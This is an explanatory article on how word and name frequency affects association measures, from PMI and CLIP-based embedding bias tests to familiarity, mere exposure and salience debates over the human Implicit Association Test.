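# How often words and concepts appear: frequency effects on associations in vision-language models and in human implicit-association tests

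## Counts in training data and the tests that measure associations

Vision-language models are machine-learning systems trained on images together with text, mostly pictures and captions from the web. They learn which words go with which pictures, and they also pick up associations between groups of people and jobs, traits or feelings. Researchers measure these associations with tests modelled on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task that psychologists introduced in 1998 to study attitudes people may not report when asked. In both psychology and research on these models, a test score may partly reflect how often a name, word or picture occurs, as well as what it is associated with.

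Three properties of the training data could explain why a model places the word "nurse" nearer to pictures of women than to pictures of men. The first is co-occurrence, meaning that "nurse" and women may often appear together in the same caption or image-caption pair. The second is term frequency, which is how often "nurse" appears overall. The word may be unusually rare or common, and the model may handle rare and common words differently whatever they mean. The third is the base rate, which is the share of the data that one group makes up. If women make up more of the data than men, nearly every word will appear with them more often. Only co-occurrence beyond what term frequency and base rates would produce shows that the data link nursing with women in particular.

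### Pointwise mutual information

A raw count of shared captions mixes all of this together. If one simply ranked words by how often they occur alongside "nurse", the top of the list would be "the" and "of", as Recchia and Nulty (2017), in *Improving a Fundamental Measure of Lexical Association*, point out for word associations in general. The usual correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, applied to associations between words:

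PMI(x, y) = log( P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) )

For captions, P(x, y) is the share of captions that contain both words, and P(x) and P(y) are the shares that contain each word. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio of P(x, y) to P(x)P(y). If the words occurred independently, this ratio would be 1 and the PMI would be zero. A positive PMI means that the words appear together more often than they would by chance, and a negative PMI means that they do so less often.

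Suppose a data set holds one million captions. "Woman" appears in 100,000 of them, "nurse" in 2,000, and both in 800. By chance, "woman" would appear in a tenth of the "nurse" captions, or 200. The actual number is four times that, so the PMI is log 4. "Man" appears in 150,000 captions and "tourist" in 2,000, of which 300 also contain "man" and 200 contain "woman". The PMI of "tourist" is zero with both words, because it appears with each as often as expected by chance. The raw counts make "tourist" look like a male word only because "man" appears in 1.5 times as many captions as "woman".

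PMI is known to be unreliable for rare words, which matters for uncommon names and jobs. If "phlebotomist" appears in 20 of the million captions, 8 of them with "woman", chance would give 2. The ratio is again 4 and the PMI is the same as for "nurse", but it rests on far fewer captions. If three of those eight captions had left out "woman", the ratio would drop to 2.5, whereas three fewer captions for "nurse" would change its ratio by less than half a percent. If the captions are treated as independent draws, the plausible range for the ratio is about 2 to about 6 for "phlebotomist" and 3.8 to 4.2 for "nurse". At the extreme, two words that each occur once, in the same caption, get a PMI of log 1,000,000 from a single coincidence. Such coincidences are frequent because any large body of text has many more rare words than common ones.

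Recchia and Nulty tried six ways of reducing the scores of rare words and compared the results with human judgments of how related two words are. Only two consistently matched or beat plain PMI. One multiplies the PMI by a discount that depends on the counts; in the example, it would take about 15% off the score of "phlebotomist" and 0.2% off that of "nurse". The other raises a word's count to the power 0.75 before turning it into a probability, which slightly raises the probability assigned to rare words. A cruder remedy is to leave rare words out. Qu and Xie (2025) did this in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, using the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. They kept only the 21,718 words with a frequency above 10,000. This makes the PMI values trustworthy but gives no results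 for uncommon names.

### How CLIP learns from image-caption pairs

Whether a model's associations follow the counts in its training data depends on how the model learns. For most of the vision-language models in this literature, the learning method is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) developed at OpenAI and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million image-text pairs that they collected using 500,000 search terms. They limited each term to 20,000 pairs, which evened out term frequency somewhat.

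CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a caption. Each embedding can be pictured as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar they are. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. During training, the model receives a batch of N images with their N captions and computes the cosine for every combination of image and caption. N of these are real pairs and the other N² − N are mismatches. Training raises the cosines of the real pairs and lowers those of the mismatches. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every batch contained more than a billion mismatches.

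The pulling and pushing come from a guessing task. For image i, the model gives each caption j in the batch a probability,

probability of caption j = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ)

where s is the cosine, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ is a number called the temperature, which starts at 0.07 and changes during training. Say an image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and of 0.20 and 0.10 with two others. The formula then gives its own caption a probability of 0.77. Training adjusts both networks to bring that figure closer to 1, and at the same time runs the task in the other direction, from captions to images.

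Suppose CLIP trains on the million captions above, with their images, and goes through them 32 times, as Radford and colleagues did with their data. "Nurse" and "woman" would then appear together 25,600 times, and "phlebotomist" and "woman" 256 times. Each time, training brings one image and its caption closer together by changing network weights that are also used for every other input. This also brings the caption closer to whatever else the photograph shows, such as a corridor or a blue wall. Over 800 different photographs, these incidental details vary and their effects mostly cancel, while the woman is there each time, so the changes that bring "nurse" captions closer to pictures of women add up. Over eight photographs, much less cancels, and the corridor may end up as close to "phlebotomist" as the woman does.

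The push works against this, and common words get most of it, just as they get most of the pull. A random batch of 32,768 from the example would hold about 3,300 captions with "woman", 66 with "nurse" and, on average, less than one with "phlebotomist". Training therefore pushes a picture of a woman away from thousands of captions that contain "woman" but belong to other pictures.

Where the two forces balance, the result has an exact form, which Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, set out. The best possible guesser would give each caption y its true probability for the image x, P(y | x). In a very large batch, captions turn up in proportion to P(y), so the model's own probability for y is proportional to P(y) × exp(g(x, y)), where g is the cosine divided by the temperature. For the two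 to agree, exp(g(x, y)) must be proportional to P(y | x) / P(y), and that is the ratio inside the PMI. The same argument from captions to images leaves room for just one constant:

g(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + constant

A perfectly trained CLIP would score an image and a caption by their pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much likelier they are to appear together than if they were independent. Stuart and Wolf (2026), in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, proved that CLIP's two separate networks can approximate any such pattern arbitrarily closely. Real models may well fall short. Uesaka and colleagues note that training may not find the best solution, and that a cosine between embeddings of limited length cannot express every pattern. The theory also applies to whole images and whole captions, while researchers use the PMI of two words in captions as a stand-in.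 This misses a woman in a photograph if the caption contains "nurse" but not "woman".

If the balance were all that mattered, term frequency would have no effect, since "nurse" and "phlebotomist" have the same PMI with "woman". Frequent pairings have an advantage because training brings them closer to the balance. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived this mathematically in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, for a much simplified network that learns by the same kind of pulling and pushing. Its neurons respond to a feature in proportion to the feature's frequency, so a feature a tenth as common as the most frequent one ends up about a tenth as strong. Imbalance also leaves fewer neurons that specialise in a single feature. The analysis covers a single attention layer and not CLIP itself, but such an effect could be large in models trained on web data,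 which *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling* describes as very uneven.

*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) grouped vision-language training data by content and found a few very large clusters and many small ones.

*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP with ordinary image classifiers, which learn from a fixed list of labels. The experiments suggest that CLIP's accuracy on a class of objects depends on how often the class occurs in the training data, but less than an ordinary classifier's does. Part of the reason is that each training batch contains only some of the classes. In one data set, a batch of 1,024 pairs held only about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so a rare class did not have to compete with every common class at every step. Training an ordinary classifier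 with a random selection of the classes each time also reduced its bias toward common classes, though very uneven data still made the models more biased.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) counted how many training captions matched various short visual descriptions and found that the rarer descriptions tended to get higher CLIP similarity with images. A more frequent word therefore does not always have higher similarity scores. The paper suggests that rare descriptions are more specific and easier to match to a picture. Dividing by P(y), as in the PMI, would also raise the scores of rare descriptions.

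### The embedding association test

Most researchers measure bias in embeddings with a test from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016). The paper applied the test to GloVe, a model that learns word embeddings from web text, and reproduced a range of associations that psychologists had found in people, from flowers and insects to race and gender. The test is easy to apply to CLIP because CLIP places images and words in one space. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) represents the groups and the attributes each with either pictures or words, in all four combinations. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes several earlier CLIP studies that compared images of two groups with sets of attribute words.

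The test needs two sets of targets, X and Y, which stand for the groups, and two sets of attributes, A and B. For each single target w it computes how much closer w lies to A than to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with A − mean cosine of w with B

The score for the whole test is the difference between the two groups, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the targets together:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y

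In a small example with invented similarities, X is two pictures of women, Y is two pictures of men, A is the words "nurse" and "midwife", and B is the words "engineer" and "mechanic".

| Picture | Mean cosine with A | Mean cosine with B | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Woman 2 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Man 1 | 0.21 | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| Man 2 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The mean of s is 0.04 for the women and 0 for the men. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.033, so d is about 1.2. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) repeats a convention from psychology in which 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A d of 1.2 would count as very large, although the cosines behind it differ by a few hundredths. If every difference in the table were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.2. Because the standard deviation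 covers both groups together, d cannot exceed 2 when the groups are of equal size, however strong the association.

A large d can also arise by chance. To check for this, the test reshuffles the targets into new groups of the same size and counts how often a reshuffled version gives a larger difference than the real one. Four pictures allow only six groupings, and here one of the other five gives the same difference as the real one (it swaps Woman 2 for Man 2). The ten standard versions of the test use between 6 and 32 words per target group, which allows far more groupings.

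The subtraction removes some effects of frequency but not others. Suppose the words in A lie 0.05 closer to every picture simply because of how often they appear. Every s rises by 0.05, and d does not change. Frequency changes the score only when it affects the two groups differently, for instance when one group's names are rare and rare names lie close to rare attribute words, whatever those words mean. Matching the stimuli for frequency is one way to guard against this.

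The geometry of the embeddings can also distort the score. In many models, the embeddings occupy a narrow part of the space, so any two of them have a high cosine similarity. Ono and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.997 among 2,000 random embeddings from the language model GPT-2, compared with 0.192 for GloVe. They then rescaled the embeddings of seven models to vary equally in all directions and reran the ten standard tests. More than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance, and some effects grew while others shrank. The study used word tests, but cosine-based scores for images rest on the same assumption about geometry.

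### The Implicit Association Test

The embedding test copies the logic of the IAT, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, designed for people. A participant sits at a computer and sorts words as fast as possible with two keys, one for each hand. In the race version, with first names as stimuli, one order of the task runs as follows:

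1. Names appear one at a time. The participant presses the left key for Black names and the right key for White names.
2. Words such as "lucky" and "poison" appear. Pleasant words go left and unpleasant words go right.
3. Names and words alternate. Black names and pleasant words share the left key; White names and unpleasant words share the right.
4. Only names appear, with the keys reversed: White names left, Black names right.
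5. Names and words alternate again. White names and pleasant words now share the left key, and Black names and unpleasant words the right.

Other participants do the two combined tasks in the opposite order. The test relies on the idea that people respond faster when two categories that share a key already go together in their minds.

In their first experiment, Greenwald and colleagues used two pairs of target categories, flowers versus insects and musical instruments versus weapons. Trials came in blocks of 50, and each combined task had one practice block followed by three scored blocks. The word "error" appeared for 300 milliseconds after a mistake. Before scoring, the researchers dropped the first two trials of each block, raised response times under 300 milliseconds to 300, and lowered those over 3,000 to 3,000. They ran the statistical tests on the logarithms of the times but also reported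 the untransformed times. The IAT effect is the mean response time in the pairing that goes against the expected association minus the mean in the pairing that fits it.

In one implicit-association test, responses were slower with the incompatible pairing than with the compatible one (flowers with pleasant words, for example). The difference was 223 milliseconds for students who did the compatible pairing first and 129 milliseconds for those who did it second. The order of the blocks affects the result even when attitudes don't differ, so researchers vary it between participants.

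The two tests have the same structure. Each uses four sets of stimuli, with 25 words per set in the flower-insect case. Each also gives a relative score, so a positive result for flowers may mean that flowers are pleasant, that insects are unpleasant, or some of both, and the score can't distinguish between these. But the IAT measures a person's response times, which depend on practice, attention and the order of the tasks. The embedding test measures distances in a trained model, which are the same on every run with the same inputs.

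Both kinds of study report an effect size, d, but it means something different in each. Greenwald and colleagues found a mean flower-insect effect of 166.8 milliseconds across 32 students, with a standard deviation of 140.2 between students, which gives a d of 1.19. This d reflects how consistent the effect is from person to person. In the embedding test, the standard deviation is calculated across words or pictures within one model, so the same d in a model and in a group of people does not mean the associations are equally strong.

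Frequency affects response times in the IAT because participants recognise more familiar names faster. As in the embedding test, part of this effect cancels out. If participants take 50 milliseconds longer to respond to every Black name in both combined tasks, the difference between the tasks stays the same. The objection that White participants simply know White names better therefore holds only if familiarity speeds up one pairing more than the other.

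## Familiar and unfamiliar names in the race Implicit Association Test

The first race IATs represented White Americans by first names such as Wendy and Brandon, and Black Americans by names such as Latoya and Tyrone. Fewer people in the United States are named Latoya than Wendy, so most participants have met the name Latoya less often. If people like a name more when they have met it often, they will pair "Wendy" with "lucky" more easily than they pair "Latoya" with it, whatever they think of White and Black people. Familiarity would then speed up the pairing of White names with pleasant words and slow down the opposite pairing, so its effect would not cancel out when the two are compared.

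Dasgupta, Greenwald and Banaji (2003), in *The First Ontological Challenge to the IAT*, an essay on the early years of the test, recall the question of familiarity as one of the most persistent they faced. Most people readily accepted that the flower-insect version measured a liking for flowers, but they looked for other explanations for the results of the race version, which works the same way. Familiarity was a reasonable one, because psychologists already knew that exposure alone can make people like something more.

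### Repeated exposure and liking

The classic evidence comes from *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968). In the first experiment, 72 participants looked at cards with strange seven-letter words, such as "lokanta", for about two seconds at a time and repeated each word after the experimenter. Some words came up once, others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. Zajonc then told the participants that these words, and two they had not seen, were Turkish adjectives, and asked them to guess on a scale from 0 to 6 whether each one meant something bad or good. Each word appeared at every frequency across participants, so the result could not come from some words simply sounding nicer. All 12 words got higher average ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them at most twice.

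Saying a word 25 times also makes it easier to pronounce, and people might enjoy that ease. Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters, which participants only had to look at. Ratings again rose with exposure for all but one character. Psychologists call this rise the mere exposure effect.

The ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 1 to 5 had about as much effect as going from 5 to 25. Under this rule, the effect depends on the ratio between two frequencies. Ten more encounters with a word would barely change its rating if someone had already seen it a thousand times. Zajonc used this to explain why another team failed to find the effect with ordinary English words. But if people have encountered "Wendy" ten times as often as "Latoya", the rule predicts a difference in liking even when they know both names well.

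Later research makes that prediction less certain. In a meta-analysis of 268 exposure curves from 81 articles, liking first rose and then fell with repeated exposure, at least for things people see. In many experiments the effect starts to shrink after 10 or 20 presentations. An adult has probably met most of the names in a race IAT more often than that. It is hard to say whether the curve for a nonsense word shown over a few minutes also applies to a name heard over many years, but the curve gives some reason to expect the largest differences for names that participants hardly know.

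What a thing appears with also affects how much people like it. *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning* (Zajonc, Markus and Wilson, 1974) reports that participants liked both initially pleasant and initially unpleasant stimuli better the more often they saw them, except when something unpleasant accompanied every exposure. So term frequency and co-occurrence can have opposing effects in people too. Someone who often hears a name, but always in bad news, may not come to like it more.

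Frequency and valence are also linked in ordinary language. Zajonc asked 100 students which word in each of 154 pairs of opposites had the more favourable meaning, and looked up both words in a count of printed English. The preferred word was also the more frequent one in 126 pairs. For example, "happiness" occurred 761 times and "unhappiness" 49 times. Across 555 adjectives for describing people, the correlation between likeability and the logarithm of frequency was 0.83. One reason may be that there are more words for bad things, so each is used less. Unless researchers prevent it, the pleasant words in an IAT will tend to be more common than the unpleasant ones.

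This suggests that familiarity could also affect the score without making participants like the names more. Participants might find it natural to pair common names with common words and rare names with rare words. In a related account, called salience asymmetry, people pair the categories that stand out, such as unfamiliar names and unpleasant words. Rare names cause separate problems in language models.

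Researchers can directly test the effect of exposure on IAT scores by controlling how often participants see a meaningless word. Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues did this in *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation* with visitors to Project Implicit, a research website that offers IATs to the public. The study used two nonsense words, "fevkani" and "lokanta". Participants first saw one of them on a screen 2, 3, 6 or 12 times, depending on their group, and the other once or not at all. They then took an IAT in which they sorted both words along with good and bad words.

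People were slightly faster when the word they had seen more often shared a key with good words. The average effect was 0.15 standard deviations among 749 participants in the first experiment and 0.18 among 592 in the second. It was clearest for people who remembered correctly which word had appeared more often. In the second experiment, another 599 people took a different test, in which one of the nonsense words flashed up before each good or bad word they had to classify. This test showed no effect of exposure, but it was much less reliable than the IAT, so the result doesn't show whether exposure had changed what people liked or only how they performed in the IAT.

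Familiarity therefore does affect IAT results, as the objection holds, but its effect in these experiments was small. The name-based race IAT examined in the next tests gave an effect of 0.93 standard deviations, five or six times as large. The comparison is rough, because seeing a nonsense word for a minute is very different from hearing names over a lifetime. To measure how much familiarity contributes to the race effect, researchers had to test the names themselves.

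### Names matched for frequency

An obvious way to control for differences in familiarity is to choose equally common names. In *Measuring the Automatic Components of Prejudice*, Rudman, Greenwald and colleagues (1999) did this for religion by matching Jewish and Christian surnames on their frequency in the US census. Participants still associated the Christian names with pleasant words more readily.

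The frequency of the names in the population therefore cannot explain the preference. Familiarity still could, because census figures measure how many people have a name, not how many of them a participant has met. Someone who grew up mostly among Christians may know many more people with Christian surnames than with equally common Jewish ones.

Ottaway, Hayden and Oakes (2001), in *Implicit Attitudes and Racism*, matched White, Black and Hispanic names on how common they were and how familiar people said they were. White participants still found it easier to pair pleasant words with White names than with Black or Hispanic names. The study also found a strong preference for flowers over insects when the flower and insect names were equally frequent, which helps to show that controlling for frequency doesn't eliminate every IAT effect.

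In a further study, which they did not publish in a journal, Dasgupta, Greenwald, Banaji and Debbie McGhee varied the frequency of Black and White names across four IATs. They based frequency on internet counts, which they checked against the 1990 census, and on people's ratings of how common the names were. If familiarity produced the preference for White names, the preference should have been largest when the White names were common and the Black names rare. They report that it was instead larger when the names were equal in frequency. They had meant to include the study in their journal article on familiarity but dropped it after the reviews.

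Neither of their two published accounts gives the size of the effects, so it's hard to know how strong this evidence is. The result does contradict the simplest version of the objection. A possible explanation is that participants must recognise a name as Black before any association with Black Americans can affect their response. If they hardly know the name, they may sort it slowly in both pairings, and the difference between the pairings may shrink.

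Matching names by frequency also changes other things about them. To make two sets of names equally common, a researcher has to use rarer White names, more common Black names, or both. Many White people may also have the more common Black names, which would weaken those names' connection with race. Rare White names may sound old-fashioned or upper-class. So when the effect grows or shrinks after matching, the cause may be frequency or something else about the new names.

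### Estimating the effect at equal familiarity

Dasgupta, McGhee and colleagues (2000), in *Automatic Preference for White Americans*, used names that differed in familiarity, measured the difference for each participant, and estimated what the IAT effect would be if the names were equally familiar. This meant they did not have to find names matched for familiarity.

The participants were 75 psychology students at the University of Washington, of whom 35 were White, 22 Asian and 18 from other groups. Before the IAT, they did two tasks in which they pressed a key for "known" or "unknown" to tell real names from invented ones, such as Nekar and Bralla. One task contained eight typically White names and the other eight typically Black names. The researchers used speed to measure familiarity instead of asking participants, whose answers about Black names might have depended on how they wished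 to appear.

The students took 711 milliseconds on average in the task with White names and 928 in the task with Black names. They made mistakes on 3% of trials with White names and 18% with Black names. So the critics were right that these participants knew the White names much better. In an IAT with the same 16 names, the students were 140 milliseconds faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words than when Black names did.

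For each participant, the researchers now had a familiarity gap (the extra time taken in the task with Black names) and an IAT effect. They fitted a straight line through the 75 points:

IAT effect = a + b × familiarity gap

The slope b is how much the IAT effect grows for each extra millisecond in the familiarity gap. The intercept a is the expected effect when the gap is zero, meaning that someone recognises Black and White names equally fast. The intercept would be zero if familiarity explained the whole effect, whereas if familiarity explained none of it, the slope would be zero and the intercept would equal the average effect of 140 milliseconds.

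The intercept was 92 milliseconds, and both it (p = 0.009) and the slope (p = 0.02) differed significantly from zero. A fitted line passes through the averages of both measures, here a gap of 217 milliseconds and an effect of 140. The predicted IAT effect therefore rises by 48 milliseconds, from 92 at a gap of zero to 140 at the average gap. By this estimate, about a third of the average effect is associated with familiarity, and the rest would remain without it. The slope reported in the paper, 0.27, implies a share closer to two fifths. The two estimates differ probably because the researchers analyzed the logarithms of the times.

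The paper's subtitle, *Eliminating the Familiarity Explanation*, is fair if the explanation is that familiarity produces the whole effect. But the abstract makes the stronger claim that familiarity does not compromise the race associations in the IAT, which is hard to reconcile with a significant slope. A researcher measuring how strongly these students associated White people with pleasant things would get quite a different answer from 92 milliseconds than from 140.

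The familiarity gap only weakly predicted which students would have large IAT effects. Its correlation with the effect was 0.23, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation between students. It could still account for a third of the average effect, because almost all the students knew the White names better, which could raise almost everyone's score.

The students who knew White names relatively better also didn't report liking White people more. The correlations between the familiarity gap and scores on five questionnaires about racial attitudes were all between −0.12 and −0.04. If familiarity had affected the IAT by making students fonder of White Americans in general, these correlations might have been at least slightly positive. But familiarity could have made students like the names without changing their views of the group, and people don't always answer such questionnaires candidly.

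### How far to trust the intercept

The estimate of 92 milliseconds is not very precise, since the paper's test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 24 to 160 milliseconds. Familiarity could therefore account for anywhere from none to most of the average effect, although the significant slope is evidence that it accounts for some.

Another problem is that very few students were near the point of equal familiarity. Judging by the paper's test of the difference, the average gap was nearly two standard deviations above zero. If the gaps followed a bell curve, only two or three of the 75 students would have recognised the Black names as fast as the White ones. So the intercept depends on assuming that the line stays straight down to zero. That assumption isn't safe, because Zajonc's curves were straight only against the logarithm of frequency, though recognition time may behave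 differently from frequency.

Random error in the familiarity measure is probably more serious. Each student's gap is the difference between two average times, each from 32 trials, and will vary a good deal by chance. This noise flattens the fitted line but leaves the average gap unchanged, so the intercept is too high and some of the effect of familiarity counts as preference.

If only half the variation in the measured gaps reflected real differences between the students, the true slope would be twice as steep, familiarity would account for 96 milliseconds of the IAT effect, and the intercept would fall to 44 milliseconds. The intercept would reach zero if the real share of the variation were about a third. Reliability that low would be poor but is possible, and the paper doesn't report how reliable the gap measure was.

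There could also be an error in the opposite direction. Students may have been slow with the Black names partly because names like Latoya resemble invented ones like Lucena more than Wendy does. Part of the 217 milliseconds would then come from resemblance, so a student who knew both sets equally well would still show a gap. If resemblance added 100 milliseconds, that student's gap would be 100 milliseconds, where the line predicts an IAT effect of about 114.

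Dasgupta and colleagues checked for this using a part of the IAT in which students only sorted Black names from White ones. That part had no invented names, so if resemblance alone had caused the slow responses, speed in the two tasks should have been unrelated. The correlation was 0.32 after they adjusted for each student's general speed, which suggests that the recognition task did measure something about how well each student knew the names. But resemblance would slow everyone down by a similar amount, and a constant delay doesn't affect a correlation, so resemblance could still have contributed to the average gap.

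Rudman and colleagues had used the same type of regression for names typical of young and old people, measuring familiarity by participants' ratings. They found a slope near zero and a large intercept, which suggests that familiarity contributed little or nothing to the preference for young names. The result is further evidence that IAT effects can exist without a difference in familiarity, but noise in the ratings would flatten this regression line too. The size of familiarity's contribution also seems to depend on the categories and names in the test, so the one-third share found for race can't be assumed to hold for other IATs.

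### Faces instead of names

Dasgupta and colleagues also gave the same students an IAT with photographs of eight Black and eight White people from a university's website, all smiling and similarly dressed. None of the people pictured was famous, so the students should have been equally unfamiliar with all of them. If the race effect had come only from knowing White names better, it should have disappeared in this test.

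The effect was smaller with faces than with names, but it didn't disappear. The students were 81 milliseconds faster when White faces shared a key with pleasant words, compared with 140 milliseconds for names. This is stronger evidence than the intercept that something besides the familiarity of the names is involved, because it doesn't depend on a fitted line or on measuring familiarity.

A test that uses names may also pick up attitudes to social class, because some names that Americans recognise as Black are more common in poorer Black communities. A preference that remained when the test used university photographs of well-dressed people instead is less likely to be about class.

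The 59-millisecond difference between the two tests may not be due to familiarity alone, because the tests differed in other ways. Responses were faster with pictures, and there is some evidence that easier versions of the IAT produce smaller effects. Participants also had to switch between looking at pictures and reading words, which may have weakened the effect. The photographs may also have brought to mind successful young Black professionals, whom participants might have viewed more favourably than Black people in general. The regression gave a similar figure of 48 milliseconds for familiarity, but given these other differences, the agreement may be a coincidence.

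### When the less familiar side wins

Most of these studies tried to remove the difference in familiarity. A tougher test sets familiarity against the expected preference. Rudman and colleagues had Americans sort the names of obscure American presidents and well-known Russian leaders. The participants associated the American names with pleasant words more readily, although they knew the Russian ones better. Familiarity therefore can't have produced this preference, though it may have reduced it.

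Nosek, Banaji and Greenwald (2002), in *Math = Male, Me = Female, Therefore Math ≠ Me*, compared words and symbols from mathematics with the names of little-known places. Women associated pleasant words more strongly with the places than with mathematics, while men preferred mathematics. If familiarity alone made things seem pleasant, both groups would have preferred mathematics. The women's unpleasant associations with mathematics must have outweighed any advantage from familiarity.

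Dasgupta and colleagues wrote that studies like these "decisively laid the familiarity explanation to rest". The studies do make it very hard to maintain that the IAT measures only familiarity. But results for American presidents and mathematics may not apply to first names, because a strong preference can outweigh familiarity in one test while familiarity inflates a weaker preference in another. Of these studies, only the 2000 regression estimated familiarity's contribution to the race effect, and it found that familiarity did contribute.

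### Knowing a name and knowing a group

The 2003 essay leaves one form of the objection open. Dasgupta and colleagues distinguish familiarity with the stimuli in a test from familiarity with the group they represent. Someone may know the names Malik and Latoya well from television but have no Black friends or colleagues. Matching names on frequency controls only for familiarity with the names.

The photographs have the same limitation. A student who has never seen any of the 16 people may still have grown up seeing many more White faces than Black ones, and so may find White faces more familiar in general.

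Familiarity with a group is a different objection from familiarity with names. If someone appears to prefer White people because they know White names better, the test result is wrong. But if someone associates Black people with less pleasant things because they have little contact with them, the test may be measuring a real attitude, with lack of contact as one of its causes. Dasgupta and colleagues think this is likely. They point to older research in which contact between groups reduced prejudice under certain conditions, and add that prejudice can also lead people to avoid contact.

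However, they doubt that contact explains everything. Women and men live together far more than Black and White Americans do, so women are surely familiar with men, yet women's IAT scores show a much more negative attitude towards men than towards women.

One result in the 2000 data fits the idea that the two kinds of familiarity are connected. The gap in recognising names correlated at 0.23 with the IAT effect for names and at 0.18 with the effect for faces. Knowing the name Malik doesn't help a student sort a photograph of a stranger, so if the gap had measured only knowledge of names, the second correlation should have been close to zero. The gap might instead reflect how much contact each student had had with Black people, which would affect both tests. With 75 students, though, 0.18 is not significantly different from either zero or 0.23.

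## Implicit Association Tests with nonwords and foreign names

In the flower-insect IAT, participants respond faster when insects share a key with unpleasant words. Brendl, Markman and Messner (2001), in *How do indirect measures of evaluation work?*, replaced the flowers with nonwords, which are meaningless strings of letters. Participants then responded faster when insects shared a key with pleasant words and nonwords shared a key with unpleasant words. If the IAT measures liking, this result implies that participants liked insects more than nonwords.

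That is hard to believe, since most people dislike insects and a nonword has no meaning to dislike. Mere exposure explains little of it, having had only a small effect in the IATs with nonsense words. Brendl and colleagues suggested that low familiarity alone may produce the pattern that researchers had taken as evidence of prejudice. This matters for the race IAT because some names are close to nonwords for some participants, such as the University of Washington students who confused real Black names with invented ones.

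The three experiments tested predictions from random walk models of decision-making. In these models, a person looking at a word gradually gathers evidence for one key or the other, and presses a key when the evidence reaches a threshold. Someone who finds a block difficult can raise the threshold, which makes all their responses slower but more accurate. Brendl and colleagues found evidence that participants shift their thresholds during an IAT. A block may therefore be slow because the words provide evidence for the wrong key, because the participant has become more cautious, or both. They concluded that researchers can't infer a single cause, such as prejudice, from an IAT result.

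A higher threshold explains how a difficult block becomes even slower, but not why people found it difficult to pair insects with unpleasant words.

### Sorting by what stands out

Rothermund and Wentura (2001), in *Figure-Ground Asymmetries in the Implicit Association Test (IAT)*, proposed an explanation that doesn't require anyone to dislike nonwords. It starts from a shortcut people can use when sorting names into old and young. They can watch for old names and press one key for those and the other for everything else, rather than keep two rules in mind.

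Which category people watch for depends on what catches their attention. Unpleasant things usually attract more attention than pleasant ones, and unfamiliar things more than familiar ones. The words used as category labels also affect attention. People normally ask how long something is, so "short" is the less usual word and attracts more attention than "long".

In a combined block, the participant sorts two pairs of categories. If nonwords and unpleasant words share the left key, the participant can press left for whatever stands out and right for the rest, ignoring what the words mean and even which pair of categories an item belongs to. If nonwords share a key with pleasant words, this rule fails because the two categories that stand out need different keys. The participant then has to work out which pair each item belongs to before choosing a key, which takes time.

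This account, called salience asymmetry, predicts the result for insects. "Beetle" names something unpleasant, but it is a familiar word, so it doesn't stand out next to letter strings.

Rothermund and Wentura tested the account on 16 psychology students at the University of Trier. In an ordinary IAT with old and young people's first names, the students were 114 milliseconds faster when old people's names shared a key with bad words. The researchers then replaced the bad words with nonwords and the good words with neutral ones. The students were still 72 milliseconds faster when old people's names shared a key with nonwords, although old age has no obvious connection with meaningless letters.

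If people merge the two sorting tasks into one in the easy block, switching from a name to a word should slow them less there than in the hard block. In the same data, switching added 50 milliseconds in the easy blocks and 98 in the hard ones, and the pattern was similar with nonwords and with good and bad words.

In another experiment, eight students practised by pressing a key only for young names and then only for bad words. In the IAT that followed, they were 73 milliseconds faster when young names shared a key with bad words, the reverse of the usual effect. A few minutes of practice had presumably not changed their opinion of old people. But the researchers also told them to concentrate on young names and bad words, gave them points for responding quickly to these, and labelled the other categories "not young" and "not bad". With such strong hints, the students may have adopted the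 shortcut deliberately, which people in an ordinary IAT might not do.

### Varying salience and valence separately

Rothermund and Wentura followed this up with four series of experiments in *Underlying processes in the implicit association test* (2004). They measured salience outside the IAT, because otherwise they could have called any category salient to fit the result. They showed people four items at a time and asked whether all four belonged to the same category. If one category holds attention more, people should take longer over displays made up mostly of its members. By this measure, nonwords stood out more than words, old names more than young ones, and negative words more than positive ones.

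*Paradigms we live by*, an essay by Wentura and Rothermund on what the IAT measures, describes how they then changed salience without changing meaning. Participants sorted names as old or young, and sorted neutral words, half of them yellow and half green, by colour. When all the names were also yellow, green was the rarer colour and stood out, and participants were faster when green shared a key with old names. When the names were green, participants were faster when yellow shared a key with old names, so an association between old age and a particular colour is unlikely to explain the results.

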